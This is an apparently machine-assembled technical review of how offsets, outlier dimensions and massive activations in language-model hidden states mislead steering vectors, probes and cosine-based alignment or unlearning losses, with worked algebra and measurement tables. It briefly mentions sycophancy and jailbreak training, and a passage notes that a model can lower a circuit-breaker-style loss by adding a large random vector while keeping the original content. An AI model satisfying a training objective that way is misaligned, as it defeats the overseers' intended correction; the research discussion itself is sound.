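# How the geometry of hidden states can mislead steering vectors and representation-based alignment losses

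## Hidden states and the methods that act on their directions

A language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, or vector, at each stage of its computation. These vectors are its hidden states. To control a model, researchers often look for a direction in the hidden states that seems to represent a concept such as honesty. They then add that direction to the hidden states while the model writes, or train the model until its hidden states move toward or away from it. But hidden states also contain a lot of information unrelated to the concept. When does a direction, or a training objective computed on hidden states, track surface properties of text (topic, length, punctuation, position) instead of the concept it is named after?

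Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this failure in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores how well a method brings a given concept into a model's answers, and clustered the example instructions into five topics. They then built two sets of examples of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. From each set they computed a steering vector to add during generation, defined as the average hidden state of a concept's examples minus the average over all the concepts. The vector from the skewed set pointed mostly along the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.849, where 1 would mean the same direction. The steering score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed set, on a scale that runs to 2. When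 they subtracted the topic component, using known topic labels, the score rose to 0.583, so the topic seems to account for the whole loss.

Xenos and colleagues planted only a topic, though they name response length as another property that can get mixed in. Length has a direction of its own. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes a linear predictor of how many tokens remain in an answer, trained on Llama-3.1-8B as it solved school mathematics problems. Adding the predictor's direction at layer 24 with strength +8 lengthened the average answer from 227 tokens to 283, and subtracting it (strength −8) shortened the average to 155. If the texts that show a concept are also longer than the texts that don't, the difference between their average hidden states will probably contain some of that direction.

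### Vectors, layers and the residual stream

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes how a transformer, the standard kind of language model, processes text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table gives each token a starting vector. A series of layers then transforms the vectors, mixing in information from other tokens. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. Phi-2, the main model in Tuomi's *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026), has 32 layers, and each vector has 2,560 coordinates.

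A layer does not replace the vector it receives. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes. The running sum is the residual stream. Anything that enters the sum stays there unless a later layer cancels it, which is why a vector added at one middle layer can affect everything downstream. In models that generate text from left to right, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The last token can therefore reflect the whole text, while the first token reflects nothing but itself.

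The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. When one vector is a hidden state and the other is a direction of length 1, the dot product gives how far the hidden state extends along that direction. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both vectors' lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In spaces this large, chance alone almost never produces a high cosine similarity. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound showing that a random direction in 2,560 dimensions has less than one chance in 100,000 of having a cosine similarity above 0.1 or below −0.1 with a given concept direction.

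The assumption that a concept can be treated as a direction is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. Braun thinks its strong form, that all or nearly all features are directions, is almost certainly false for transformers. But he finds plenty of evidence that some features are approximately linear over a useful range, which is all that steering requires.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

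In AI safety, alignment usually means getting a model to behave as people intend, or in accordance with their values. Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers also use the word for the degree to which the internal representations of two systems agree. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys this second usage and distinguishes it from agreement in behaviour. Two systems with very different internals can produce identical outputs, just as quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list.

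The two meanings of alignment are related. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) reports that systems whose similarity judgments resemble people's learn human values faster and more safely, although Muttenthaler and colleagues cite cases in which closer agreement of representations did not improve behaviour. The more important link for this report is that researchers pursue both kinds of alignment with losses (quantities that training is meant to reduce) computed on hidden states.

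In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use alignment of representations to pursue alignment in the safety sense. To stop a model from agreeing with users' mistaken opinions, they train it so that its hidden states on a prompt containing the opinion match its original hidden states on the same prompt without it. Before any training, they tested the idea in the small model Gemma 2 2B by copying the hidden states from the clean prompt into its run on the prompt with the opinion. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Matching hidden states can evidently change behaviour, but this result doesn't establish whether a particular measure of the match tracks the right thing.

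### Methods that find and use directions

Most steering starts from a difference in means. One collects texts $x^+$ that show the concept and texts $x^-$ that do not, records a hidden state for each at some layer, and subtracts the averages:

$$v = \text{mean of } h(x^+) - \text{mean of } h(x^-).$$

During generation the method replaces the hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Variants differ in how many examples they use and at which tokens they act. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises them, Activation Addition subtracts a single pair of prompts and adds the result at one token, whereas Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs, reads the last token of each, and adds the vector at every token it generates. Xenos and colleagues rescale $v$ to length 1 and make $\alpha$ proportional to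 the length of the hidden state they are changing.

Researchers can also get a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier (often logistic regression) that tells the two groups of hidden states apart. The probe's weights form a vector that can serve as the concept's direction. This vector need not match the difference in means. A coordinate's average can differ between the groups while its values vary so much within each group that it is of little use for classification, and the probe can then give it a small weight.

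Some training methods change a model's weights to raise or lower the cosine similarity between hidden states. *Right Makes Might* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for making the hidden states of its correct solutions to a mathematics problem point the same way just before it writes the answer. Circuit breakers, a safety method, push the cosine between a model's current and original hidden states on harmful material down to 0, as described in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025). Cosine is also commonly used to preserve representations. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) uses it to keep a model's hidden states close to those of a teacher model, on the grounds that the lengths of hidden states vary across layers and tokens and can dominate a squared distance.

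Other losses push hidden states toward a fixed target vector, often a random one. Researchers use these for unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model. Dang and colleagues tested concept directions as the target shift. In Zephyr-7B, a truthfulness direction taken from a probe cut accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 54.4% to 28.2%, about as much as a random vector did (25.6%). It also raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 39.0% to 44.9%, while the random vector left that score at 38.4%. So the content of the target affects the trained model's behaviour. Presumably this would also hold if the target accidentally encoded a topic or a length, though Dang and colleagues did not test that.

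### Offsets, outliers and massive activations

Several easily confused features of hidden states can distort these methods. The *shared offset* is the mean hidden state over general text, a vector common to all inputs. *Anisotropy* is the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions, usually measured by the mean cosine similarity of unrelated tokens or texts. An *outlier dimension* is a coordinate whose mean or variance across many tokens is far larger than that of the other coordinates. A *massive activation* is an extremely large value in a few coordinates at a few tokens, typically the first.

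Imagine a model whose hidden states have just three coordinates, and two unrelated tokens, A and B, in it.

| What the hidden states contain | Token A | Token B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Content plus an offset of (3, 3, 3) | (4, 3, 3) | (3, 4, 3) | 0.97 |
| The same offset, content 100 times larger | (103, 3, 3) | (3, 103, 3) | 0.06 |
| Content plus an offset of (0, 0, 10) | (1, 0, 10) | (0, 1, 10) | 0.99 |
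| Content plus a coordinate that swings between 10 and −10 | (1, 0, 10) | (0, 1, −10) | −0.99 |

A shared offset of (3, 3, 3) makes unrelated tokens look nearly identical, although no coordinate stands out. The same offset hardly matters if the rest of each vector is much larger, so anisotropy depends on the offset's relative size. If the offset is confined to one coordinate, that coordinate is also an outlier dimension. A coordinate that swings between large positive and large negative values is an outlier dimension too, but if both signs are equally common, it adds nothing to the offset and the cosines of random pairs average about zero. Measured anisotropy would then be low even though one coordinate determined every comparison.

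A massive activation would not show up in the table. Suppose the first token of every text is (0, 0, 1000) and the rest are ordinary. The cosine between A and B is still 0. But averaging alone makes the vector for a text depend on the text's length, because the first token adds 10 to the third coordinate of the average in a 100-token text, enough to swamp the content, and 5 in a 200-token text.

That last step depends on *pooling*, the rule that turns a text's many token vectors into one. The common choices are the last token's vector and the mean. Builders of steering vectors sometimes leave out the first token, as *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does, because it is an *attention sink*, a token that draws much of the model's attention while carrying little information. The choice can greatly change how similar texts appear. For ten unrelated sentences in Mamba,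 a non-transformer model, *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999 between the final internal states and 0.453 between averages of the token outputs.

Real models show all four features. In Phi-2, Tuomi found that the mean hidden state is 0.33 to 0.44 times as long as a typical hidden state in most layers. The shared offset depends on what counts as general text, since the mean directions for prose and for code had a cosine of only 0.76 to 0.84 after the model's rescaling step. In *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) measured a mean cosine of 0.92 between random sentence pairs in the multilingual model XLM-R, and a single coordinate of the hundreds in each vector contributed 0.77 of that. They also note that high anisotropy can occur with no outlier dimension, as in the (3, 3, 3) case.

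Massive activations are more extreme. Sun and colleagues found values of about 2,000 in LLaMA2-7B, compared with a median magnitude of about 0.2. These values appeared in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and barely changed between inputs. The same model has ten outlier dimensions by a standard definition, but neither of these two coordinates is among them.

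### What counts as being misled

A politeness direction should give about the same reading for two equally polite emails, even if one is three times as long as the other. If the readings differ consistently across many such pairs, the direction responds to length. More generally, a direction or a loss misleads to the extent that it responds to a surface statistic while the concept stays fixed. This test requires varying the statistic without changing the concept, which is not always possible. For example, length is part of what "concise" means. Toxic text usually has negative sentiment, so Braun expects some overlap between the toxicity and sentiment directions whatever the method.

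The error can occur even when someone only measures similarity, without steering or training a model. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that unrelated questions have an average cosine similarity above 0.90 in several Qwen models. In those models, a cosine of 0.92 is not evidence that two texts have similar meanings. The study subtracts each model's baseline before comparing languages.

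Subtracting the average hidden state of one group of texts from that of another cancels any constant offset, but the resulting direction includes every other average difference between the groups, intended or not. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from logical inference. The models it studied tended to answer "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) even when the right answer was "contradiction". On the contradiction items, success therefore meant that the model had answered "contradiction", and failure almost always meant that it had answered "entailment". A vector built by subtracting failures from successes was bound to contain a preference between the labels, whatever else it captured about reasoning. Balancing the examples does not always prevent this kind of bias. In *Analysing the Generalisation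 and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised whether "A" or "B" marked the desired answer, but on many datasets their vectors still steered more strongly toward one letter than the other.

Training on a loss adds a further risk, because the model can lower the loss in unintended ways. As the paper on collapsing irrelevant representations points out, a model can lower the cosine similarity to its original hidden states by adding a large random vector, which leaves the original content in place. The initial value of such a loss also depends on where in the text it is computed. Wang and colleagues measured cosine similarities between correct solutions of about 0.4 in the middle of the reasoning, 0.84 at the token just before the answer marker, and above 0.9 within the answer.

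Faults in the examples need different repairs from faults in the geometry. The topic-skewed vectors of Xenos and colleagues would have gone wrong in a perfectly even space too, and a better mix of examples prevents the problem. In the three-coordinate model, the huge first token distorts vectors computed from texts that match on everything except length. One can match the lengths too, leave out the first token, or correct the vectors afterwards.

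## What the algebra predicts

Arithmetic alone can show which methods each of these features distorts, and roughly how badly. Write a hidden state as

$$h = m + s,$$

where $m$ is the shared offset, identical for every text, and $s$ is everything that varies between texts. Call $s$ the content, although it includes length and punctuation as well as meaning. The numbers below are round ones that keep the sums easy; sizes in trained models vary a great deal.

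### A shared offset

Suppose $m$ has length 10, the content of each text has length 1, and all of these vectors are at right angles to one another. Two unrelated texts then have a cosine similarity of

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{|m|^2 + s \cdot s'}{|m|^2 + 1} = \frac{100 + 0}{101} = 0.990.$$

Centring removes $m$ and reduces the cosine similarity of two texts with unrelated content to 0. Before centring, even two texts with exactly opposite content score 99/101 = 0.980, so every pair scores between 0.980 and 1.

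In this case the offset compresses the range of cosines but preserves the ranking of pairs. The ranking goes wrong when texts' content vectors differ in length, which mean pooling can cause. If the content vectors of different tokens are unrelated and each has length 10, their average over $L$ tokens has a length of about $10/\sqrt{L}$, which is 2 for a 25-token text and 1 for a 100-token text. Two unrelated short texts then have a cosine of 0.962 and two unrelated long ones 0.990, so the long pair looks more similar only because its texts are longer.

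The shared offset $m$ doesn't affect a difference in means, because the subtraction cancels it, so centring the hidden states beforehand changes nothing. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) states the general rule that adding a constant vector to every hidden state changes raw cosines but not differences or cosines computed after centring. The offset also isn't a problem for a linear probe with a bias term, a constant in its score that can absorb the offset.

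By contrast, the average over texts *with* the concept, with nothing subtracted, has a cosine of 0.995 with $m$ if the average content has length 1. The one-class means of two unrelated concepts then have a cosine of 0.990 with each other. Steering with either would mostly add what every text already has.

The cancellation also fails if the offset isn't constant. Tuomi's mean directions for prose and code differed, so if one group contained more code than the other, part of that difference would remain in the steering vector. Even a constant offset affects steering strength when a method sets that strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length, as Xenos and colleagues do. In the example, a step of 10% of that length is as long as the entire content component.

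### What a cosine loss pushes on

Training moves a model along the gradient, the direction of change that improves the loss fastest. For two hidden states of equal length $R$ and cosine $C$, the gradient of the cosine with respect to one of them is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial h} = \frac{h' - C\,h}{R^2} = \frac{(1-C)\,m + (s' - C\,s)}{R^2}.$$

The term $-C\,h$ removes the part of $h'$ that lies along $h$, because lengthening $h$ doesn't change the angle. With the numbers above, the part along $m$ in the numerator has length 0.099, and the content part, which is nearly $s' - s$, has length 1.41. If training could move one hidden state freely, almost all of the movement would bring its content toward the other text's content. The offset would mainly shrink the gradient, making it about 70 times smaller than it would be with no offset.

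But training changes weights, and all texts share the weights. Take the extreme case of a parameter that adds the same vector to every hidden state. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients for the two hidden states in the pair:

$$\frac{(1-C)(h + h')}{R^2} = \frac{(1-C)(2m + s + s')}{R^2}.$$

The contents average out over many pairs, leaving only $m$, so the update enlarges the offset. Doubling $m$ from 10 to 20 raises the cosine similarity between unrelated texts from 0.990 to 0.9975. This cuts the loss $1-C$ by three quarters without bringing the contents of any two texts closer.

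Cosine losses can therefore easily make hidden states more collinear through whatever part of the model acts on all texts alike, but they can also align content through parts that act on texts differently. Ordinary weight updates do some of both, and the algebra doesn't determine the proportions. The choice of pairs also matters a lot. If the loss pulls every text in a batch toward every other, the contents of the targets average to about zero, and the gradient on each hidden state mostly shrinks its own content. If the loss also pushes non-matching pairs apart, the gradient on the shared parameter becomes proportional to $(C_{\text{non-matching}} - C_{\text{matching}})\,m$, which shrinks the offset once matching pairs are more similar than non-matching ones.

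Losses that lower a cosine, such as the one in circuit breakers, have the opposite problem. In the example, erasing all the content but keeping the offset leaves the cosine between the new and original hidden states at 0.995, while erasing the offset but keeping all the content lowers it to 0.10.

### Noise from one outlier dimension

A constant offset cancels in a difference in means, but a coordinate that varies widely does not. If each average covers $n$ texts and a coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$ within each group, the sampling error of the difference has a standard deviation of

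$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

Take 1,000 texts per group, 4,096 ordinary coordinates with $\sigma = 1$, and a true difference between the groups of length 4. The errors in the ordinary coordinates have a combined squared length of about 8.2. Adding one outlier dimension with $\sigma = 200$ contributes another 80. The cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is then typically

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{16 + 8.2 + 80}} = 0.39,$$

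compared with 0.81 without the outlier. One coordinate does far more damage than the other 4,096 together.

| Texts per group | Cosine with the true direction, no outlier | With one outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

More data fixes the problem, but making up for the outlier takes nearly eleven times as many texts. Matched pairs require fewer texts. If the coordinates of the two texts in a pair have a correlation of 0.9, most of the variation cancels, and 1,000 pairs are as effective as 10,000 unmatched texts per group.

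The error is random, so it has no fixed meaning, and a new sample may reverse its sign. This makes the common check of building the vector twice from separate samples and comparing the results unreliable. With 1,000 texts per group in each sample and outlier errors of typical size, the two vectors have a cosine of about 0.92 if the errors happen to share a sign, which looks like excellent agreement, and about −0.61 if the signs are opposite.

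### A huge first token

In the three-coordinate model, a first token with a value of 1,000 in one coordinate makes the average over a text depend on the text's length. The average in that coordinate is 50 for 20 tokens and 25 for 40. If texts with the concept have 20 tokens and texts without it have 40, the difference in means contains a component of 25 caused only by text length. If the true difference has norm 4, the resulting vector has a cosine of only 0.16 with the concept direction. If the method rescales the vector to norm 1, steering moves the hidden state along the concept direction by about a sixth of the intended amount.

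Unlike the outlier's noise, this component doesn't shrink as more texts are added, though it does shrink as the texts get longer. With 200 and 400 tokens, it is 2.5. Matching the groups' average length doesn't quite remove it, because the pooled value depends on the average of $1/L$. If every text in one group has 30 tokens, while half of the other group's texts have 20 and half have 40, the average lengths are equal but the pooled values are 33.3 and 37.5, a difference about as large as the true one.

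Leaving out the first token removes the component entirely in this example. It might not in LLaMA2-7B, because the first full stop or line break also has massive activations.

### The best direction for telling texts apart

The difference in means ignores how much each coordinate varies, and a good detector can't afford to. A direction $w$ gives each hidden state a score $w \cdot h$. If the group means differ by $\delta$, the average scores differ by $w \cdot \delta$. The scores vary within each group with variance $w^\top \Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how every pair of coordinates varies together within a group. Ronald Fisher's criterion is to maximise

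$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives $\Sigma w \propto \delta$, so the best direction is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

If the coordinates vary independently, Fisher's weight for each coordinate is its shift divided by its variance. Suppose the groups' means differ by 4 in an ordinary coordinate with standard deviation 1 and by 10 in an outlier with standard deviation 200. The difference in means is (4, 10), which points mostly along the outlier. If the distributions are bell-shaped, this direction has an AUROC of 0.52. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Fisher's weights are (4, 0.00025), with an AUROC of 0.998.

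The gap can be smaller in real hidden states, but still large. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares detectors of hallucinated answers on hidden states with about 4,000 coordinates. Projecting onto the raw difference in means gave an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.920 for a version of Fisher's direction and 0.952 for regularised logistic regression. The Fisher version used shrinkage, which pulls the estimate of $\Sigma$ toward a simpler matrix. A step like this is often necessary because, with 1,000 texts per group and 4,096 coordinates, the plain estimate of $\Sigma$ has no inverse.

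### Why it need not be the best steering vector

Detecting a concept and producing it can require different directions. Suppose the presence of a cat in a text adds (1, 0) to the hidden state and a happy tone adds (1, 1). A probe that measures "cat" without interference from "happy" must be at right angles to (1, 1), so it uses (1, −1). The probe for "happy" is (0, 1). Each probe responds only to its own concept. But if someone steers by adding the cat probe (1, −1), the cat reading rises by 2 and the happy reading falls by 1. Adding the cat vector (1, 0) raises only the cat reading. If happiness has the same wide distribution in texts with and without cats, Fisher's formula approaches the direction of the probe (1, −1), while the difference in means is (1, 0).

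*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a two-feature example of this kind and proves that much stranger arrangements are possible. In one, each concept's vector is a piece of its own plus ten times a shared vector $a^*$, and its probe is the same piece plus ten times another shared vector $b^*$. The pieces and the two shared vectors are all nearly at right angles to one another. Any two concept vectors then have a cosine of about 0.99, while each has a cosine of only about 0.01 with its own probe. The probes still work as long as few concepts are present at once.

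A difference in means would not cancel $a^*$ here, because texts without the concept lack that concept's share of $a^*$. Steering vectors for unrelated concepts would be nearly identical. This proves only that such arrangements are possible, and Garg and colleagues also show that they cannot occur if all the concept vectors and probes have lengths close to 1.

Yao and colleagues explain the difference between probes and steering vectors by changing the units of a coordinate. If all its values become ten times larger, a steering vector needs a component ten times larger to have the same effect, but a probe needs a weight ten times smaller. No fixed rule for converting one into the other works for every such change, so the conversion requires first choosing a way to measure lengths and angles.

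There is some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that difference-in-means directions classified true and false statements about as well as logistic regression did, but had more causal influence on the models' outputs. But they apply the inverse covariance when classifying new data from the same distribution, which makes their probe the same as Fisher's linear discriminant.

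A model's own components may also act like Fisher probes. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to draw information from. A head's weights define pairs of directions, called singular vectors, one for the token that attends and one for the token that receives attention. They prove that if a head learns to respond to one particular pair of features, its top singular vectors are those features multiplied by the inverse of a matrix that records how all the features are spread through the space. This product has the same form as $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. The multiplication rotates the vectors away from the features unless the features are evenly spread.

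Franco and colleagues tested how closely singular vectors match features when the geometry is uneven. They built a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and stretched the features along one random direction, up to nearly the most uneven level they had estimated for GPT-2. The average cosine between features and their closest singular vectors stayed above 0.75, and undoing the inverse multiplication raised it. This is encouraging for reading features from attention weights, but the features were frozen while the head trained, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors in real models may follow the overrepresented directions instead.

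### Is cosine similarity arbitrary?

The cosines discussed so far have been misleading but well defined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) argue in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosines are not well defined under some training objectives. They study linear recommender models, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

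Suppose a model makes predictions from the dot products of user and item vectors, and two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Doubling the first coordinate of every item and halving the first coordinate of every user leaves all the dot products, and so all the predictions, unchanged. But the items are now (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. Doing the same to the second coordinate instead would have given −0.6. If the training objective depends only on the predictions, it has the same value in all three cases.

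One of the two objectives that Steck and colleagues analyse has this freedom. It penalises the size of the product of the two learned matrices, so stretching one matrix leaves the loss unchanged if the other cancels the stretch. In the full-sized version of the model, one allowed stretch makes the cosine between every pair of different items 0. The other objective penalises the user and item vectors separately. This fixes the cosines, but it remains unclear whether they are the best measure of semantic similarity. In simulated data with 1,000 items in five clusters, reasonable choices of stretch produced very different patterns of similarity. *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems* (2015) had already made a similar point about unregularised factorisation.

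*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result for models trained on dot products but attributes it to the training. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, or computes the loss on vectors after rescaling them to length 1, then stretching a coordinate generally breaks the constraint, so the freedom to stretch disappears. Rescaling after training does not help, because the stretch has already changed the angles.

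This is largely right, but the proof wrongly assumes that any stretch must change the length of at least one item. Changes to different coordinates can cancel. If every item has the form $(\pm 1, \pm 1)/\sqrt{2}$, multiplying the first coordinate by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$ leaves every length at 1 but changes the cosine between $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ from 0 to 0.5. The claim needs items varied enough to rule out such coincidences, as large real collections usually would be.

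The dispute is also smaller than the papers' titles suggest. Steck and colleagues attribute the problem to the freedom in the learned vectors, not to cosine itself, and the first remedy they list is to train on cosine similarity. Neither side addresses a shared offset. Rescaling the hidden states in the first example to length 1 still leaves unrelated texts with a cosine of 0.990.

The exact result probably doesn't carry over to the hidden states of language models. A typical transformer divides each hidden state by a measure of its overall size before a layer reads it. Stretching one coordinate changes that size by different amounts for different texts, so later weights can't exactly undo the stretch. Yao and colleagues find that weights can exactly undo a similar change to vectors inside attention heads, so cosines between those vectors depend on an arbitrary choice, but this doesn't affect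 the residual stream. Still, Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse, and a next-token loss gives no direct reason for cosines at a middle layer to measure similarity of meaning.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, raise the same problem at the model's output. A language model has an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary. It computes next-token probabilities from the dot products of these vectors with the final hidden state $\lambda(x)$ of the text $x$:

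$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)).$$

Any invertible linear change to the output vectors leaves every probability the same if the hidden states change to compensate. The training loss therefore doesn't determine the angle between two concept directions.

Their solution is to choose a different inner product (a generalised dot product, from which one can compute lengths and angles). They require that concepts which can vary independently be at right angles. Language and gender are such a pair, because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi", "reine". Assuming that such concepts are also uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they arrive at

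$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \gamma',$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the output vectors over all tokens. This *causal inner product* is the ordinary dot product after whitening. The requirement leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they have no principle for choosing.

The inner product also converts probes into steering vectors. The difference between the output vectors of "queen" and "king" works as a probe, since its dot product with a hidden state shows which of the two words the model gives a higher probability. Multiplying that difference by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ gives the steering vector. Fisher's formula also multiplies by an inverse covariance, but it starts from a difference between hidden states and produces a probe. Multiplying by an inverse covariance therefore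 does not improve steering vectors in general.

In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, the vectors for most pairs of 27 concepts were nearly at right angles under this inner product. The exceptions were mainly pairs of related concepts. Adding the male-to-female vector to the final hidden state of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. Across the test prompts, adding this vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" and left the odds of "King" over "king" nearly unchanged.

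Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that whitening makes almost everything look orthogonal. They tested this and related work by the same group and found the same near-right angles for words of joy and sadness, which should be opposites. They also found them for categories of random words and for random output vectors that didn't come from a trained model. This is a strong objection to treating the right angles as evidence that the inner product captures meaning, but it doesn't undermine the steering result, because random vectors would not turn "king" into "queen".

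Ordinary angles may still be meaningful in a trained model, even though the loss does not determine them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows, in a simplified model, that gradient descent alone can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost at right angles in the ordinary sense. Researchers still use the causal inner product, for instance to compare language directions in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026). But Park and colleagues derived it for the final layer and left the middle layers, where most steering happens, to future work.

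### Faults in the geometry and faults in the examples

Even if two groups of texts differed only in the concept, a shared offset would inflate raw cosines and dominate a one-class mean, and a cosine loss could fall by enlarging the offset. These failures are purely geometric. Noise from the outlier would remain in any finite sample, but the length component from the first token would vanish because the groups would match in length.

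Examples skewed by topic are the reverse case, because they can distort the difference in means even when the geometry is ordinary. Suppose the concept shifts one coordinate by 1, and another coordinate is 3 for texts about sport and −3 for all others. If 90% of the texts with the concept are about sport, against 50% of those without it, the difference in means is (1, 2.4), which has a cosine of 0.38 with the concept. If both coordinates also have noise with variance 1, Fisher's direction is about (1, 0.34), with a cosine of 0.95, because it gives less weight to the topic coordinate, which varies widely within each group. But if sport and the concept always occur together, the difference in means and Fisher's direction are both (1, 6). Reweighting the coordinates can't then separate the concept from the topic, and the only remedy is to add texts in which one occurs without the other.

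The two kinds of fault can also multiply each other. In the Fisher example, the shift of 10 in the outlier dimension could come from something other than the concept. Suppose that coordinate follows punctuation, and the groups differ in punctuation by a twentieth of a standard deviation, which few people would notice. In an ordinary coordinate, this would add 0.05 to a true difference of length 4 and barely change its direction. In an outlier coordinate with standard deviation 200, it adds 10, and the cosine with the concept drops to 0.37 no matter how many texts one collects.

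## Measurements of hidden states in trained models

The harm in the worked examples depends on how long the shared offset is relative to the content, how widely an outlier dimension varies, and which tokens have the extreme values. These can only be found by measuring trained models. Most of the detailed measurements come from small models of 2018 and 2019, and only some of them hold for the larger models that people steer today.

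### Mean cosine similarity in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared three language models: ELMo (2018), a recurrent network; BERT (2018), a transformer that reads a sentence in both directions at once; and GPT-2 (2019), a transformer that reads left to right. The input sentences came from public tests of sentence similarity. For each layer, Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 word occurrences at random and averaged the cosine similarities between their hidden states.

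In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to nearly 1 in the last layer, layer 12. BERT and ELMo also tended to become more anisotropic in higher layers, although BERT's second-to-last layer had a much higher average than its last. Only ELMo's input layer, where a word's vector does not depend on its context, had an average near 0.

Ethayarajh subtracted these averages, as baselines, from the cosines between occurrences of the same word and concluded that GPT-2's last layer gives each occurrence an almost entirely context-specific vector. Two years later, this conclusion turned out to depend on a few of the vectors' coordinates.

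### Which coordinates supply the similarity

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{|u|\,|v|}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured each coordinate's share of the anisotropy by averaging its term in the cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. They drew the tokens from an 85,000-token sample of English Wikipedia, split into sequences of 128 tokens. They tested BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 12 layers and 768-coordinate hidden states.

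In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity. The other transformers were less extreme, but one to three coordinates still accounted for most of the similarity in their most anisotropic layers. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older models that give each word one fixed vector, no coordinate accounted for more than about a tenth.

A high average cosine can leave the ranking of pairs intact, as with the shared offset in the worked examples. So Timkey and van Schijndel also removed the coordinates that contributed most to the average, recomputed the cosines for the same pairs, and calculated $r^2$, the squared correlation between the new and old values. It is near 1 if the removed coordinates hardly affected which pairs looked similar, and near 0 if they almost entirely determined it.

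| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | $r^2$ without it | $r^2$ without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 0.485 | 35% | 0.853 | 0.684 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 6 | 0.382 | 79% | 0.343 | 0.338 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 4 | 0.169 | 41% | 0.983 | 0.978 |
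| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

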